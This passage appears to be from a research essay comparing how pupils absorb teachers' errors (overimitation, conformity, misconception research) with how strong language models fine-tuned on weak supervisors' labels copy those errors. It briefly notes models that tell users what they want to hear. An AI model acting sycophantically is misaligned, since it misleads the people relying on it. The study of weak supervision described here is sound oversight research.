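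The learner's reasoning is sound as long as the teacher knows about the light. If she doesn't, the gap in her knowledge leads the learner to become almost certain of something false, even though the teacher has said nothing untrue.

Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 undergraduates with a game about rectangles hidden on a board. People asked to teach a rectangle by marking two points placed most of the points that fell inside it near its corners. Learners who believed a helpful teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points near the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not.

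Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, tested the inference from silence on 85 preschoolers in a science museum. They built a toy from coloured pipes with four hidden functions: it squeaked, lit up, played notes and contained a mirror that reversed the child's face. The experimenter showed one group of children how to make it squeak, saying this was how her toy worked. She gave a second group the same demonstration but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. With a third group she pretended to find the squeak by accident, and with a fourth she demonstrated nothing. Every child then played with the toy alone.

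| What the experimenter did | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 119 | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Taught the squeak, then broke off | 180 | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Found the squeak by accident | 133 | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| Demonstrated nothing | 206 | 6.15 | 1.15 |

The second group is the most informative. These children heard the same words and saw the same demonstration as the first group, so the lesson should have drawn their attention to the squeak just as strongly, but they had a reason to think the teacher had more to show. However, the statistical tests compare the first group with the other three combined, so they don't establish a difference between the first and second groups alone.

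In a second experiment with 64 children, some watched the experimenter teach the squeak to another child, and others watched her teach it to their own parent. Children who had watched another child's lesson found 0.75 other functions on average, close to the 0.50 for children she taught directly. Those who had watched their parent's lesson found 1.31. The model predicts this result if children think that a lesson for another child would suit them too, but that a lesson for an adult might leave out things a child doesn't know. Bonawitz and colleagues admit that children may also have paid less attention to a familiar parent than to an unfamiliar child.

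### Copying steps that do nothing

Children also copy actions that they can see are useless, which is harder to explain as inference from a teacher's choices. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) gave a puzzle box to 12 young chimpanzees in a Ugandan sanctuary and 16 three- and four-year-olds in Scotland. A demonstrator pushed a tool into a hole in the top of the box, where it only hit a barrier, and then into a hole in the front, where it reached a reward. The box came in an opaque version and a clear version that made the barrier visible.

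| Median share of tool insertions into the useless hole | Chimpanzees | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box, tried first | 59% | 71% |
| Clear box, tried second | 6% | 80% |
| Clear box, tried first | 0% | 75% |
| Opaque box, tried second | 8% | 80% |

The chimpanzees behaved much as the formula for deference predicts. They relied on what they saw when they could see what the tool did, and otherwise relied on the demonstrator. Those that started with the clear box mostly kept ignoring the top hole when the box was opaque. The children copied the demonstrator whether or not they could see what the tool did.

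Horner and Whiten had tried to remove the obvious social reason for children to copy. In a pilot study, children told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying, and were keen to show her how well they could do it. So in the main experiment, she told them to get the reward however they liked, and left the room.

In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) first trained three- to five-year-olds to spot unnecessary actions, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised them for calling these silly. The experimenter then opened unfamiliar, largely transparent boxes with a mixture of useful and useless steps. On one box, the odds of carrying out the useless step were 147 times as high for children who had watched the demonstration as for children who hadn't, and on the other two they were about 22 and five times as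 high. The results from the children who hadn't watched show that the boxes were easy enough to work out alone.

Lyons and colleagues argue that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on a new object as causes of the result. On this account, the children who copied a useless step had come to believe it was necessary. Two findings fit this account well. When the experimenter turned part of a box by an awkward handle, 78 percent of the children who copied the useless turn found an easier way to do it. They apparently cared about saving effort but still thought the part had to turn. When the useless step involved a separate object that didn't touch the one with the prize, children performed it no more often than those who had seen no demonstration. Even infants expect that one object must touch another to move it, so the children could hardly have believed this step worked.

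The evidence that the belief is unavoidable is weaker. Lyons and colleagues warned 29 children that the experimenter might do something silly and told them not to copy it. Copying did not drop significantly, but with so few children, the test could easily have missed a moderate drop. In another test, the experimenter told children that the study was over and asked them to help quickly check whether the prizes were back in the boxes. Copying dropped significantly on one of the three boxes, and the drop on another was close to significant (p ≈ 0.07). Hoehl and colleagues describe a later study by McGuigan and Robertson in which children switched to the efficient method once they thought the experiment had ended.

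### Social reasons for faithful copying

Children may also copy a useless step without believing it does anything. They may want to be like the adult or please her, or they may think the step is part of how people do the task, like clinking glasses before drinking.

Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, used simple, familiar objects, so the children were unlikely to be confused about cause and effect. Still, 62 percent of them copied at least one unnecessary action. Afterwards, children who had copied an action rated it as sillier than those who hadn't. We would expect the opposite if they had copied it because they thought it was needed.

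Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) point out that if children see the useless step as a rule, they should expect others to follow it too. Hoehl and colleagues report several experiments in which children objected when a puppet skipped the step, and called its version wrong, even after the puppet had reached the goal. A wish to be liked by the adult doesn't easily explain why a child would correct a puppet.

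An audience also matters, but copying does not depend on one. In *Social learning in the real-world*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had a confederate pose as a visitor and operate it. Children and adults who then tried the box copied the stranger's useless actions, although they had not spoken to the stranger and didn't know they were in an experiment.

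Hoehl and colleagues conclude that causal beliefs and social motives both contribute, in proportions that depend on the setting. This seems right, because causal beliefs explain why children, when nobody is watching, stop copying a step that couldn't possibly work, and social motives explain why children copy steps they call silly. The two also overlap. An adult may well be wrong about how a box works, but she is a very reliable guide to how people around her use it, so a child who wants to learn the custom has good reason to copy everything. The same trust can mislead a child when the adult makes a claim about the Earth's orbit, which is not a matter of custom.

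### Knowing the answer and missing the error

In all the explanations so far, the learner has some reason to copy. But people also repeat errors without noticing that the errors conflict with what they know. Elizabeth Marsh, Lisa Fazio and other memory researchers call this knowledge neglect.

In *Creating Illusions of Knowledge* (2013), Fazio, Barber and colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions and, two weeks later, had them read stories that contained errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, people gave some of the stories' wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly at the start, including questions they had answered with the highest confidence. The stories misled people about as much on facts they had known as on facts they hadn't.

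Bayesian deference can't easily explain this. Someone who is 99 percent sure that Edison invented the light bulb, and who thinks stories get such facts right 70 percent of the time, should give Franklin only about a 2 percent chance after reading a story that credits him. More likely, people give the name they recently read because it comes to mind quickly and feels familiar, and they don't search further.

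Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning Errors from Fiction*, found that warning readers about errors in the stories did not stop them from repeating those errors later. Readers repeated fewer errors when they had to press a key each time they noticed one. They also picked up more errors from stories in simpler language, even though simpler language should have left them more attention for checking. Knowledge seems to protect people mainly when something prompts them to use it as they encounter an error.

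These readers were following a story, and nobody had told them to learn from it. A pupil may examine a teacher's explanation more closely than that, or even less closely because she assumes it is true. The studies do show that a pupil who answers a question correctly may still not notice when the teacher contradicts that answer months later.

### Agreeing in public

In social conformity, by contrast, a person notices the disagreement, privately keeps her own answer and gives someone else's. The classic demonstration is Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), in which 123 students judged which of three lines matched another in length after confederates had all named the same wrong line. The students gave the wrong answer 37 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for people judging alone. Some said afterwards that they had come to doubt their own eyes, so part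 of this was probably Bayesian deference. But errors fell sharply when students could write their answers privately.

Young children also separate what they say from what they think. In *Preschoolers (Sometimes) Defer to the Majority in Making Simple Perceptual Judgments* (Corriveau and Harris, 2010), three- and four-year-olds had to say which line was longest after several adults had chosen a wrong one. Some children went along with the adults, but when the same children had to choose a strip long enough to build a bridge, they relied on their own judgement.

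Children can copy useless steps for the same reason. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment by Nielsen and Blank in which children watched two adults open a box, one with unnecessary actions and one without. One adult then left, and the other handed over the box. Children performed the unnecessary actions if the adult who had used them stayed, but left them out if that adult had gone, so they evidently knew that the shorter method worked.

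A private test will bring back the right answer only if the learner was conforming. A pupil who has decided that her teacher is probably right now believes the wrong answer, and a pupil who has neglected her own knowledge isn't holding anything back. Both will repeat the error on an anonymous survey. (Language models that tell users what they want to hear may look like conformists, but these experiments are evidence only about people.)

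### Does ability protect a learner?

More capable learners have better reason to trust their own answers, so one would expect them to copy fewer errors. This seems to hold when they know something about the particular task. According to Hoehl and colleagues, five-year-olds who had explored a puzzle box themselves were less likely to adopt useless steps than those who had first watched a demonstration. Lauren Marsh (2019) found that children copied more unnecessary actions on new boxes than on familiar ones. With everyday routines such as making a sandwich, five-year-olds copied fewer useless steps than three-year-olds.

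Children sometimes copy useless steps even after using an efficient method themselves. Speidel and colleagues (2020) showed preschoolers an efficient two-step solution, which they copied, and then a four-step version with useless actions, which they copied too. In a similar experiment by Schleihauf and colleagues, five-year-olds who first saw the efficient method took as few useless steps as children who had watched no demonstration. The children's ages or the boxes used in the experiments may explain the difference.

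People copy actions on unfamiliar objects more faithfully as they get older. Hoehl and colleagues report that children just under two copied almost none of the useless steps on a transparent puzzle box, while adults copied nearly all of them. *From over-imitation to super-copying* (McGuigan, Makinson and Whiten, 2011) reports that adults opened such a box less efficiently than children because they copied more of the useless actions. People of all ages copied an adult more than a child. Adults understand boxes better than toddlers do, so they can't be copying because they fail to see how the box works. They are also better at remembering sequences, recognising deliberate actions and guessing what others expect of them, all of which make faithful copying easier or more attractive.

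Age is only a rough measure of ability, but comparisons among children of similar age suggest much the same. In Lyons and colleagues' study, the children who were best at identifying silly actions during training later copied just as many of them on new boxes as the children who had struggled.

General ability therefore seems to help mainly when it gives a learner other ways to find the answer. The stronger readers in Sadler and Sonnert's study made moderate gains even under poorly informed teachers, perhaps because they learned from their textbooks. A bright pupil whose only source is her teacher may just remember the teacher's mistake more accurately than her classmates do.

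## Why do misconceptions survive correct teaching, and what corrects them?

Pupils often keep their misconceptions even when the teacher is right. In Fulmer's study, most of Martha's pupils were still wrong in May about when the Earth is nearest the Sun, although she knew the answer. Researchers have several theories about why, and a ball thrown into the air is a good example for comparing them.

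### Four theories and a tossed ball

Once a ball thrown upward has left the hand, only gravity acts on it, ignoring air resistance. Gravity slows the ball on the way up, stops it for an instant at the top and speeds it up on the way down. *A History of Conceptual Change Research* (diSessa, 2014) describes a common wrong explanation in which the hand also gives the ball an upward force that gradually dies away. In this explanation, the upward force exactly balances gravity at the top, and then gravity is stronger and the ball falls.

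*Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (Posner, Strike and colleagues, 1982) proposes that learners revise their ideas much as scientists do. A learner gives up a central idea only if she is dissatisfied with it and finds the new idea intelligible, plausible and fruitful (likely to help with further problems). The two-force explanation gives a student little reason for dissatisfaction, since it correctly predicts that the ball will rise, stop and fall. The scientific explanation may also seem implausible, because it's hard to see how a ball could keep rising with nothing pushing it up.

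Posner and colleagues interviewed physics students who had finished a unit on Einstein's special relativity. One student read an explanation of a problem about clocks and repeated it without hesitation, but never compared it with the solution she had just attempted. A physics instructor who read the same passage admitted that he didn't remember it well, because he had been using it to sort out his own ideas. A student who reads as she did might do well on a test of the textbook explanation without changing her mind.

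Vosniadou (2019), in *The Development of Students' Understanding of Science*, traces the difficulty to early childhood. Infants already distinguish things that move by themselves from things that don't. Young children build on such distinctions to form what she calls a framework theory, a loose set of unspoken assumptions about the physical world. A child who assumes that lifeless things move only when something pushes them will look for an upward push on the rising ball.

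On this account, pupils interpret correct teaching through their framework theory and often combine the two. Children who hear that the Earth is round may decide that it is round but flat, like a pancake. Vosniadou describes an experiment in which elementary pupils who held everyday beliefs about day and night read the scientific explanation. Many ignored it or formed a new misconception, such as that night comes because the Sun goes behind the mountains and also because the Earth moves.

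Hybrids can be mistaken for transmitted errors because both appear only after the lessons, but a hybrid can form even when the teacher has said nothing false. The ten pupils in Sharron's class who wrote about the Earth's spinning may have formed a hybrid. A comparison class with a better-informed teacher can help to tell the two apart, since hybrids should appear there too.

Chi (2013), in *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It*, argues that some misconceptions are easy to correct and others are not. A student who thinks that the heart puts oxygen into the blood is wrong only about which organ does this, so telling her that the lungs do it usually helps. But many students think of force as a substance that an object can hold, pass on and use up. If a teacher tells them that a ball thrown upward contains no upward force, they can still think of force as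 something a ball could contain.

Chi says these students have put force in the wrong category and must move it to another, as a child does when she learns that a whale is a mammal. This is easy for the child because she already knows what mammals are. But students may have no suitable category for a process such as diffusion, which has no single cause and results from all the molecules interacting at once.

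Some misconceptions consist of several connected errors, which Chi calls a flawed mental model. About half the students in her studies thought that blood travels in a single loop from the heart to the body and back, when it also makes a separate loop through the lungs. These students knew from 5 to 35 correct facts about circulation, so a student can learn a lot about the subject and still have the wrong model. Five of eight such students adopted the correct model after reading a text and explaining it to themselves, which is encouraging, though the sample is tiny.

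diSessa doubts that most students have anything as organised as a theory. He thinks they have hundreds or thousands of small intuitions, which he calls p-prims. One is that more effort produces more result and more resistance produces less. Different problems bring different intuitions to mind, so a student may explain the tossed ball with two forces and then reason quite differently about a ball rolling across a table. Many of these intuitions are useful. The upward "force" that dies away is close to what physicists call momentum, and the balance at the top is a rough version of the conservation of energy.

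| Theory | Errors that should resist teaching most | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Posner and colleagues | Ideas that have served the learner well and whose replacements seem absurd | Problems the old idea can't solve, and a new idea that makes sense |
| Vosniadou | Ideas that depend on early assumptions about the physical world | Gradual teaching that makes pupils aware of those assumptions |
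| Chi | Ideas that put a concept in the wrong category | Teaching the right category first |
| diSessa | Ideas made of many intuitions that work well elsewhere | Practice in many contexts that reuses those intuitions |

Researchers disagree mainly about how consistent pupils' wrong ideas are. If diSessa is right, many supposed misconceptions will produce the same wrong answer only across very similar questions, and may not count as misconceptions in the sense used here. Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence*, note that studies in different countries differ widely on how consistently students explain force. Their own comparison of two Turkish cities found differences between school grades and between university subjects, but none between the cities. diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation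 in the development of the concept of force*, conclude that researchers have not defined either "coherence" or "fragmentation" well.

Vosniadou points out that both diSessa and the researchers who credit students with full theories mostly interviewed secondary-school pupils, university students and adults, who had already taken science lessons. Some of the inconsistency they found may come from hybrids that formed during those lessons. This seems plausible, and would mean young children's ideas are more consistent than older pupils'.

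The dispute is hard to settle by comparing the lessons each theory produces. According to diSessa, almost all the published teaching methods inspired by these theories work, and none is clearly superior. Researchers who disagree about the theory also recommend many of the same activities, such as class discussion.

### Do old ideas disappear?

Posner and colleagues held that a successful pupil replaces her old idea with the new one. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, tested whether the old idea goes away. They asked 65 American college students to judge 200 statements about science as true or false, as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Intuition and science agree on half of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth". The other half used the same relationships, but intuition and science disagree on them, as in "The Earth revolves around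 the sun". If students had fully replaced their old ideas, they should have found both kinds about equally easy.

| Subject | Right when intuition and science agree | Right when they disagree | Extra time when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 s |
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 0.52 s |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 0.24 s |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 0.15 s |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 s |
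| Average of all ten subjects | 84% | 63% | 0.34 s |

Students were less accurate on the counterintuitive statements in all ten subjects and significantly slower in eight. The delay remained when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers. A larger version of the study, published in 2012, had 150 students, according to Scientific American.

These results don't all show that an old idea survives alongside a new one. In mechanics and evolution, the students scored no better than chance on the counterintuitive statements, so many of them had probably never learned the science. Shtulman and Valcarcel also report a longer delay for subjects that people usually master later in life (0.51 seconds, against 0.38 for the others). But their averages for each subject imply a shorter delay for the later subjects, of 0.30 seconds.

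A more general problem is that the counterintuitive statements often use less typical examples, as in the pair "Fish are alive" and "Coral is alive". People take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, even though few ever believed that penguins weren't birds. Typicality can't explain the delay for the Earth and the Sun, but it could explain some of the other delays.

Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, tried to remove the delay by teaching. They gave 138 college students a seven-minute tutorial on either living things or matter, which explained the science and refuted common misconceptions. The students' accuracy on counterintuitive statements rose from 81 to 92 percent in the subject they studied. They also became faster, but no more than in the subject they hadn't studied, so the improvement in speed probably came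 from practice with the task. *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* reports a similar accuracy gain of about nine percentage points for children, and Shtulman and Young note that the teaching didn't make the children faster either.

The delay also lasts into old age. Shtulman and Harrington (2016) found signs of conflict between intuition and science in 48 adults with an average age of 65, more than four decades after they would have learned the science. Science professors showed the delay too, although Shtulman and Young warn that the professors answered questions from many fields outside their own. For example, a biologist who studies reactions inside cells may not often think about whether plants are alive.

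Some of the best evidence comes from a study, described by Shtulman and Valcarcel, of people with Alzheimer's disease. The patients accepted explanations that young children like, such as the idea that rain exists so that plants and animals have water to drink. Healthy adults of the same age rejected these explanations. The patients may have lost the ability to suppress an old idea, or they may have forgotten the science and worked out the childish explanation again.

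Studies of suppression itself, the ability to hold back a tempting response, also support this. In *Inhibitory control and counterintuitive science and maths reasoning in adolescence*, Brookman-Byrne, Mareschal and colleagues (2018) tested 90 pupils aged 11 to 15. After allowing for age, general ability and performance on ordinary questions, they found that pupils who were better at one kind of suppression took longer to answer counterintuitive questions, while those better at another kind answered them more accurately. Vosniadou also cites a brain-imaging study in which experts judging faulty electric circuits used brain areas involved in suppression more than novices did. This evidence is weaker because those areas are active in many difficult tasks.

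People probably keep at least some of their old ideas and learn to override them. A pupil can therefore give the right answer after a lesson and return to the wrong one later, especially when she is hurried or has forgotten the explanation. This may have happened to Kikas's pupils, who could give only everyday explanations four years after their astronomy lessons. Potvin (2017), in *The coexistence claim and its possible implications for success in teaching*, recommends that teachers stop the "war on misconceptions" and pay more attention to making the new idea last.

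### Stating the error and refuting it

A refutation text states a common misconception, says it is wrong and explains the correct idea. An ordinary textbook passage gives only the correct idea. For example, a refutation text on the seasons might begin by saying that many people think summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun, and then point out that the Earth is closest in January.

*Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) combined 44 comparisons with 3,869 participants. Refutation texts did better than other materials by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a reader from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024), a larger meta-analysis of 76 studies, also found a consistent advantage over texts without a refutation.

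One explanation is that the text brings the old idea and the new one to mind together, so the reader notices that they conflict. According to the theory that both meta-analyses draw on, the old idea stays in memory, and the reader learns to recall the new one more readily. This fits the evidence that people override misconceptions rather than erase them.

The benefit of refutation texts may fade. *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts* reports that people who had read a refutation text could apply what they had learned to another text soon afterwards, but not after a longer gap. A refutation might also teach the misconception to people who had never heard of it, though Danielson and colleagues note that such backfire effects seem rare and small.

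Chi's theory implies that refutation should work much better for a simple false belief than for a category mistake about force. Danielson and colleagues tested whether the benefit of refutation depended on many features of the studies, including whether they covered physics or another science, and found that none did. This is some evidence against Chi's theory. However, physics texts can address either kind of error, and a moderate average gain doesn't show that readers changed their whole concept of force.

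### Showing evidence that doesn't fit

A teacher can also show pupils something that their idea can't explain. Chinn and Brewer, in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, list seven ways in which scientists and pupils respond to such evidence. Only one is to change the theory. Suppose a pupil who thinks that distance causes the seasons learns that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January. She might:

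- ignore the fact
- reject it as a mistake
- decide that it belongs to astronomy and has nothing to do with the weather
- put it aside and assume that somebody will explain it later
- reinterpret it to fit her theory, by pointing out that January is summer in Australia
- make a small change to her theory, such as adding that the Earth takes six months to warm up
- accept it and give up her theory

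Some of these responses are reasonable. A pupil has seen many classroom experiments go wrong, and she would be foolish to abandon a useful idea every time one did. The reply about Australia is a good start, because it could lead her to ask why the two hemispheres have opposite seasons when they are almost the same distance from the Sun.

Pupils may also fail to notice the conflict. In one text that Chi used, students read that blood from the heart's right side goes to the lungs, while blood from its left side supplies the rest of the body. This contradicts the single-loop model, but students who held that model could take it to mean that the heart delivers oxygen to the lungs as it does to every other organ. In a later experiment by Gadgil, Nokes and Chi, students with the single-loop model compared a diagram of it with a diagram of the correct model. They learned more than students who only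 explained the correct diagram to themselves, perhaps because the comparison made the conflict easier to notice.

### Starting from what the pupil already believes

Bridging analogies avoid confronting a misconception directly. John Clement, who developed the method for physics lessons, used the example of a book on a table. Many pupils don't believe that the table pushes up on the book, but they accept that a compressed spring pushes up on a hand. The teacher therefore introduces cases in between, such as a book on soft foam and a book on a thin board that bends. At each step the pupils discuss whether the new case is really like the last one, until they reach the table, which also bends slightly.

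The method suits diSessa's theory because it extends a correct intuition to a case where the pupil wasn't using it. It also fits the theory of Posner and colleagues, who say analogies can help make a new idea intelligible. In Clement's own trials, pupils taught this way improved more than pupils in ordinary physics classes. But the teacher needs to know both the right answer and a familiar case that leads to it.

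### Correcting confident errors

Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, and then told them the right answers. On a later test, people were more likely to have corrected the errors they had made with high confidence, which one might expect to be the hardest to correct. Butterfield and Metcalfe called this the hypercorrection effect.

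One likely reason is surprise, since people pay more attention when they learn they were wrong about something they felt sure of. People also tend to be more confident about subjects they know well, and that knowledge makes the right answer easier to remember.

A confident misconception about force may still be hard to correct. The questions asked for facts, such as the capital of a country, and someone who learns the right capital has nothing else to revise. Chi calls such errors simple false beliefs. Even these corrections can wear off. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) found that the effect lasted for a week, but when people forgot a correction, they were more likely to return to their original error if they had been confident in it.

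### Can pupils correct one another?

In the methods so far, someone supplies the right answer or chooses the evidence. Discussion between pupils might work without anyone doing this. Many university lecturers ask a multiple-choice question, have students vote alone, then let them discuss it with their neighbours and vote again. More students usually get it right the second time, but they may just be copying a neighbour who seems to know the answer.

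To find out, Smith, Wood and colleagues added a step in a genetics course at the University of Colorado, as described in *Why peer discussion improves student performance on in-class concept questions* (2009). After the second vote, each student answered a new question alone. It tested the same idea in a different context, so students couldn't answer it just by remembering which option a neighbour had picked. According to Tips for Teachers' *Research Bite #73*, the study used 16 pairs of questions with 350 students, who held their discussions in groups of about three.

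Scheffer reports in *A Summary and Commentary on Smith et al.* that among students who got a question wrong at first and right after discussing it with their neighbours, 77 percent also got a new question right. Most of them had evidently learned something they could apply elsewhere. But a neighbour who knew the answer may have explained it to them, just as a well-informed teacher would.

Another result is harder to explain this way. Of the students who were wrong both before and after the discussion, 44 percent got the new question right, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. They may have kept thinking about the discussion and understood it only later. Some might also have answered the new question correctly without any discussion, because a different context can bring out knowledge that the first question didn't.

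Smith and colleagues argue that students improved even in groups where nobody began with the right answer. As Inside Higher Ed reports, they thought that a majority of the groups would have been like this. That can't be true of every question. If a share *p* of the class is right at first and students form groups of three at random, the share of groups with nobody right is

(1 − *p*)³.

When half the class is right at first, only one in eight groups of three has no member with the right answer. That share exceeds one half only when fewer than about 21 percent of the class are right, so the claim probably applies to the hardest questions.

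Hard questions offer a useful test of whether students only adopt a classmate's right answer. Suppose 20 percent of the class is right at first. About 51 percent of random groups of three then have nobody who is right. Even if everyone in the other groups adopts the right answer, only 49 percent of the class can be right after the discussion. If 60 percent are right afterward, at least 11 percentage points must have come from groups in which everyone started out wrong. Students who know the answer may also sit together, which would leave more groups with nobody who knows it and make the argument stronger.

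However, a group in which everyone is wrong can improve by luck. A student who gives up a wrong answer has three options left, and a random pick among them will be right a third of the time. The new question is better evidence than the second vote because a lucky switch on the first question doesn't help a student answer it.

Such groups could make real progress because one student may know a fact that rules out her neighbour's answer, while the neighbour sees a gap in her reasoning. This requires them to disagree. On the candle wax question in Sadler and Sonnert's study, 17 percent of pupils were right and 59 percent chose the same wrong answer. If pupils were put into random groups of three, nobody would be right in 57 percent of groups (0.83³), and all three would have the popular misconception in 21 percent of all groups (0.59³). Those pupils would probably agree at once and become more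 confident.

Discussion also works better with help from someone who knows the answer. Smith, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning*, found that discussion followed by the instructor's explanation improved students' performance substantially more than either alone. The strongest students gained nothing from the explanation alone.

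### What each method asks of the teacher

These methods differ in how much the teacher has to know, which matters if the teacher may share the pupils' misconception.

| Method | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation text | The right answer and the pupils' likely error | The benefit may fade or not carry over to new problems |
| Feedback on confident errors | The right answer | Pupils forget the correction and return to the error |
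| Bridging analogy | The right answer and a familiar case that leads to it | Pupils don't accept that the cases are alike |
| Anomalous evidence | An observation that the misconception can't explain | Pupils explain it away or don't see the conflict |
| Peer discussion | Pupils who disagree and compare their reasons | Everyone shares the same misconception |

The first three methods require a teacher who knows the truth. Refutation also benefits from a teacher who can predict pupils' mistakes, an ability Chen and colleagues linked to better results in biology. A weak supervisor lacks this knowledge on exactly the questions it labels wrongly. If it wrote a refutation for one of those questions, it would argue confidently against the right answer. Developers can include refutations in a model's training examples, but somebody still has to know which claims to refute.

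Evidence requires less of a teacher, because she can run an experiment without knowing how it will turn out. A teacher who wrongly expects a heavy ball to fall much faster than a light one of the same size can drop both and learn the answer along with the class. But a teacher who feels sure of her misconception may see no reason to run the experiment.

Peer discussion seems to require the least help, but the Colorado students still had a good deal of it. Someone who understood genetics had chosen the questions, written the options and made sure one was right.

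## When does a strong model copy a weak supervisor's mistakes?

A strong model fine-tuned on weak labels doesn't get the help that these methods give pupils, because nobody explains an answer or refutes a likely mistake. The model only gets questions paired with answers, some of them wrong, and training adjusts it to fit those answers. Even so, in most experiments it reproduces only some of the errors.

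### The original experiment

The method comes from Burns and colleagues, who used a series of models built like GPT-4, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. For each task and pair of models, they compared the strong model trained on weak labels with its weak supervisor and with a copy of the strong model trained on clean labels.

The experiments covered three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 sets of two-choice questions about subjects such as ethics and common sense. In chess, the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot responses a person would prefer. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots. The "clean" labels for this last task were the choices of human raters, who can be wrong.

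| Task | PGR after training on weak labels | As the strong model gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest strong models | PGR rises |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some pairs close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR stays low |

A falling PGR doesn't necessarily mean that larger models copy more. Burns and colleagues also used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6 percent accuracy, to supervise two newer image models. One reached 60.7 percent with AlexNet's labels and 63.7 percent with clean ones, a PGR of 0.58. The other reached 64.2 percent with AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent with clean ones, a PGR of 0.42. The second model did better with the same weak labels, and its PGR was lower only because it had more to gain from clean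 ones. This may also explain part of the fall in PGR in chess, where accuracy under the smallest supervisors hardly changed as the strong model grew.

### Larger models matched fewer errors

In all three tasks and at every model size, the strong model's agreement with its supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so it repeated some of the supervisor's errors.

Larger strong models, however, agreed with fewer of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. They suggest the errors of smaller models may be hard to fit, at least with the limited data used in fine-tuning.

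A simpler explanation is that larger models know more. On two-choice questions, a model that matches fewer of the supervisor's errors is getting more of those questions right, which a more knowledgeable model should do under any supervisor. To separate the two explanations, one would need to train copies of each model on clean labels and count how many of the supervisor's errors they match. If the larger copies also matched fewer, part of the trend would come from larger models making fewer of these errors anyway, rather than from resisting the labels.

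### Errors that models learn late

Burns and colleagues also tracked the strong model's accuracy during training. When the two models were close in size, accuracy usually rose throughout. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose and then fell, well before the model had gone through the training questions once. The model was learning patterns in the supervisor's errors that carried over to new questions. It can't simply have been memorising answers, because it had not seen any question twice.

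Stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR by about 0.15 on the language tasks and 0.05 on reward modelling. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Finding the best point also requires clean labels, which an overseer wouldn't have. Stopping when the model best fitted held-out weak labels left PGR on the language tasks about 0.10 lower than stopping at the true best point.

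Larger models matched fewer of their supervisors' errors, even though accuracy fell late in training mainly when the gap between the supervisor and the stronger model was large. Burns and colleagues counted the matching errors without stopping training early, so the count already includes the late losses. A large model apparently has more right answers to lose than a small one, and still keeps more of them.

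If most of the labels are right and the model already has much of the relevant knowledge, it can fit most of the labels quickly by answering correctly. Only the supervisor's errors are then left to learn, which would explain why the model learns them later. It should learn them sooner if they follow a simpler pattern, and Burns and colleagues tested this by changing the errors.

### Making errors easier or harder to imitate

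One experiment used a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, recorded as it read science questions. The supervisor was a simple classifier that could use only some of these numbers. The strong model was a classifier that could use all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. When trained on the supervisor's labels, the strong model did hardly better than the supervisor.

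Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and randomly flipped some until as many were wrong as before. The strong model trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves. They also randomly flipped some of one supervisor's own labels. The strong model ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

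(Adding noise is not a remedy, though. When Burns and colleagues added random errors to ordinary weak labels, the strong models imitated the supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but did not become more accurate.)

They repeated the comparison by fine-tuning whole language models on several sets of labels with the same number of errors. The errors were random in one set, fell on the longest questions in another, and in another fell on the questions that a model trained on clean labels answered most confidently and correctly. PGR varied widely between the sets. The strong model learned the errors on long questions much faster than it learned a real weak supervisor's errors. With random errors, its accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

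In the most extreme test, every question included a sentence that stated the supervisor's answer as an opinion and asked the model what it thought. The model could fit every label by repeating the opinion. Performance gap recovered (PGR) averaged 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks, so the model gave up right answers it had kept under ordinary weak labels. This looks like deference, but the same model would have to be tested without the added sentence to see whether the right answers came back.

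### Right answers that the model doesn't give

A model's internal activations can contain information that its answers don't reflect. Burns and colleagues looked for such information with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations without changing the model. They trained the probe on clean labels and averaged its accuracy over several language tasks.

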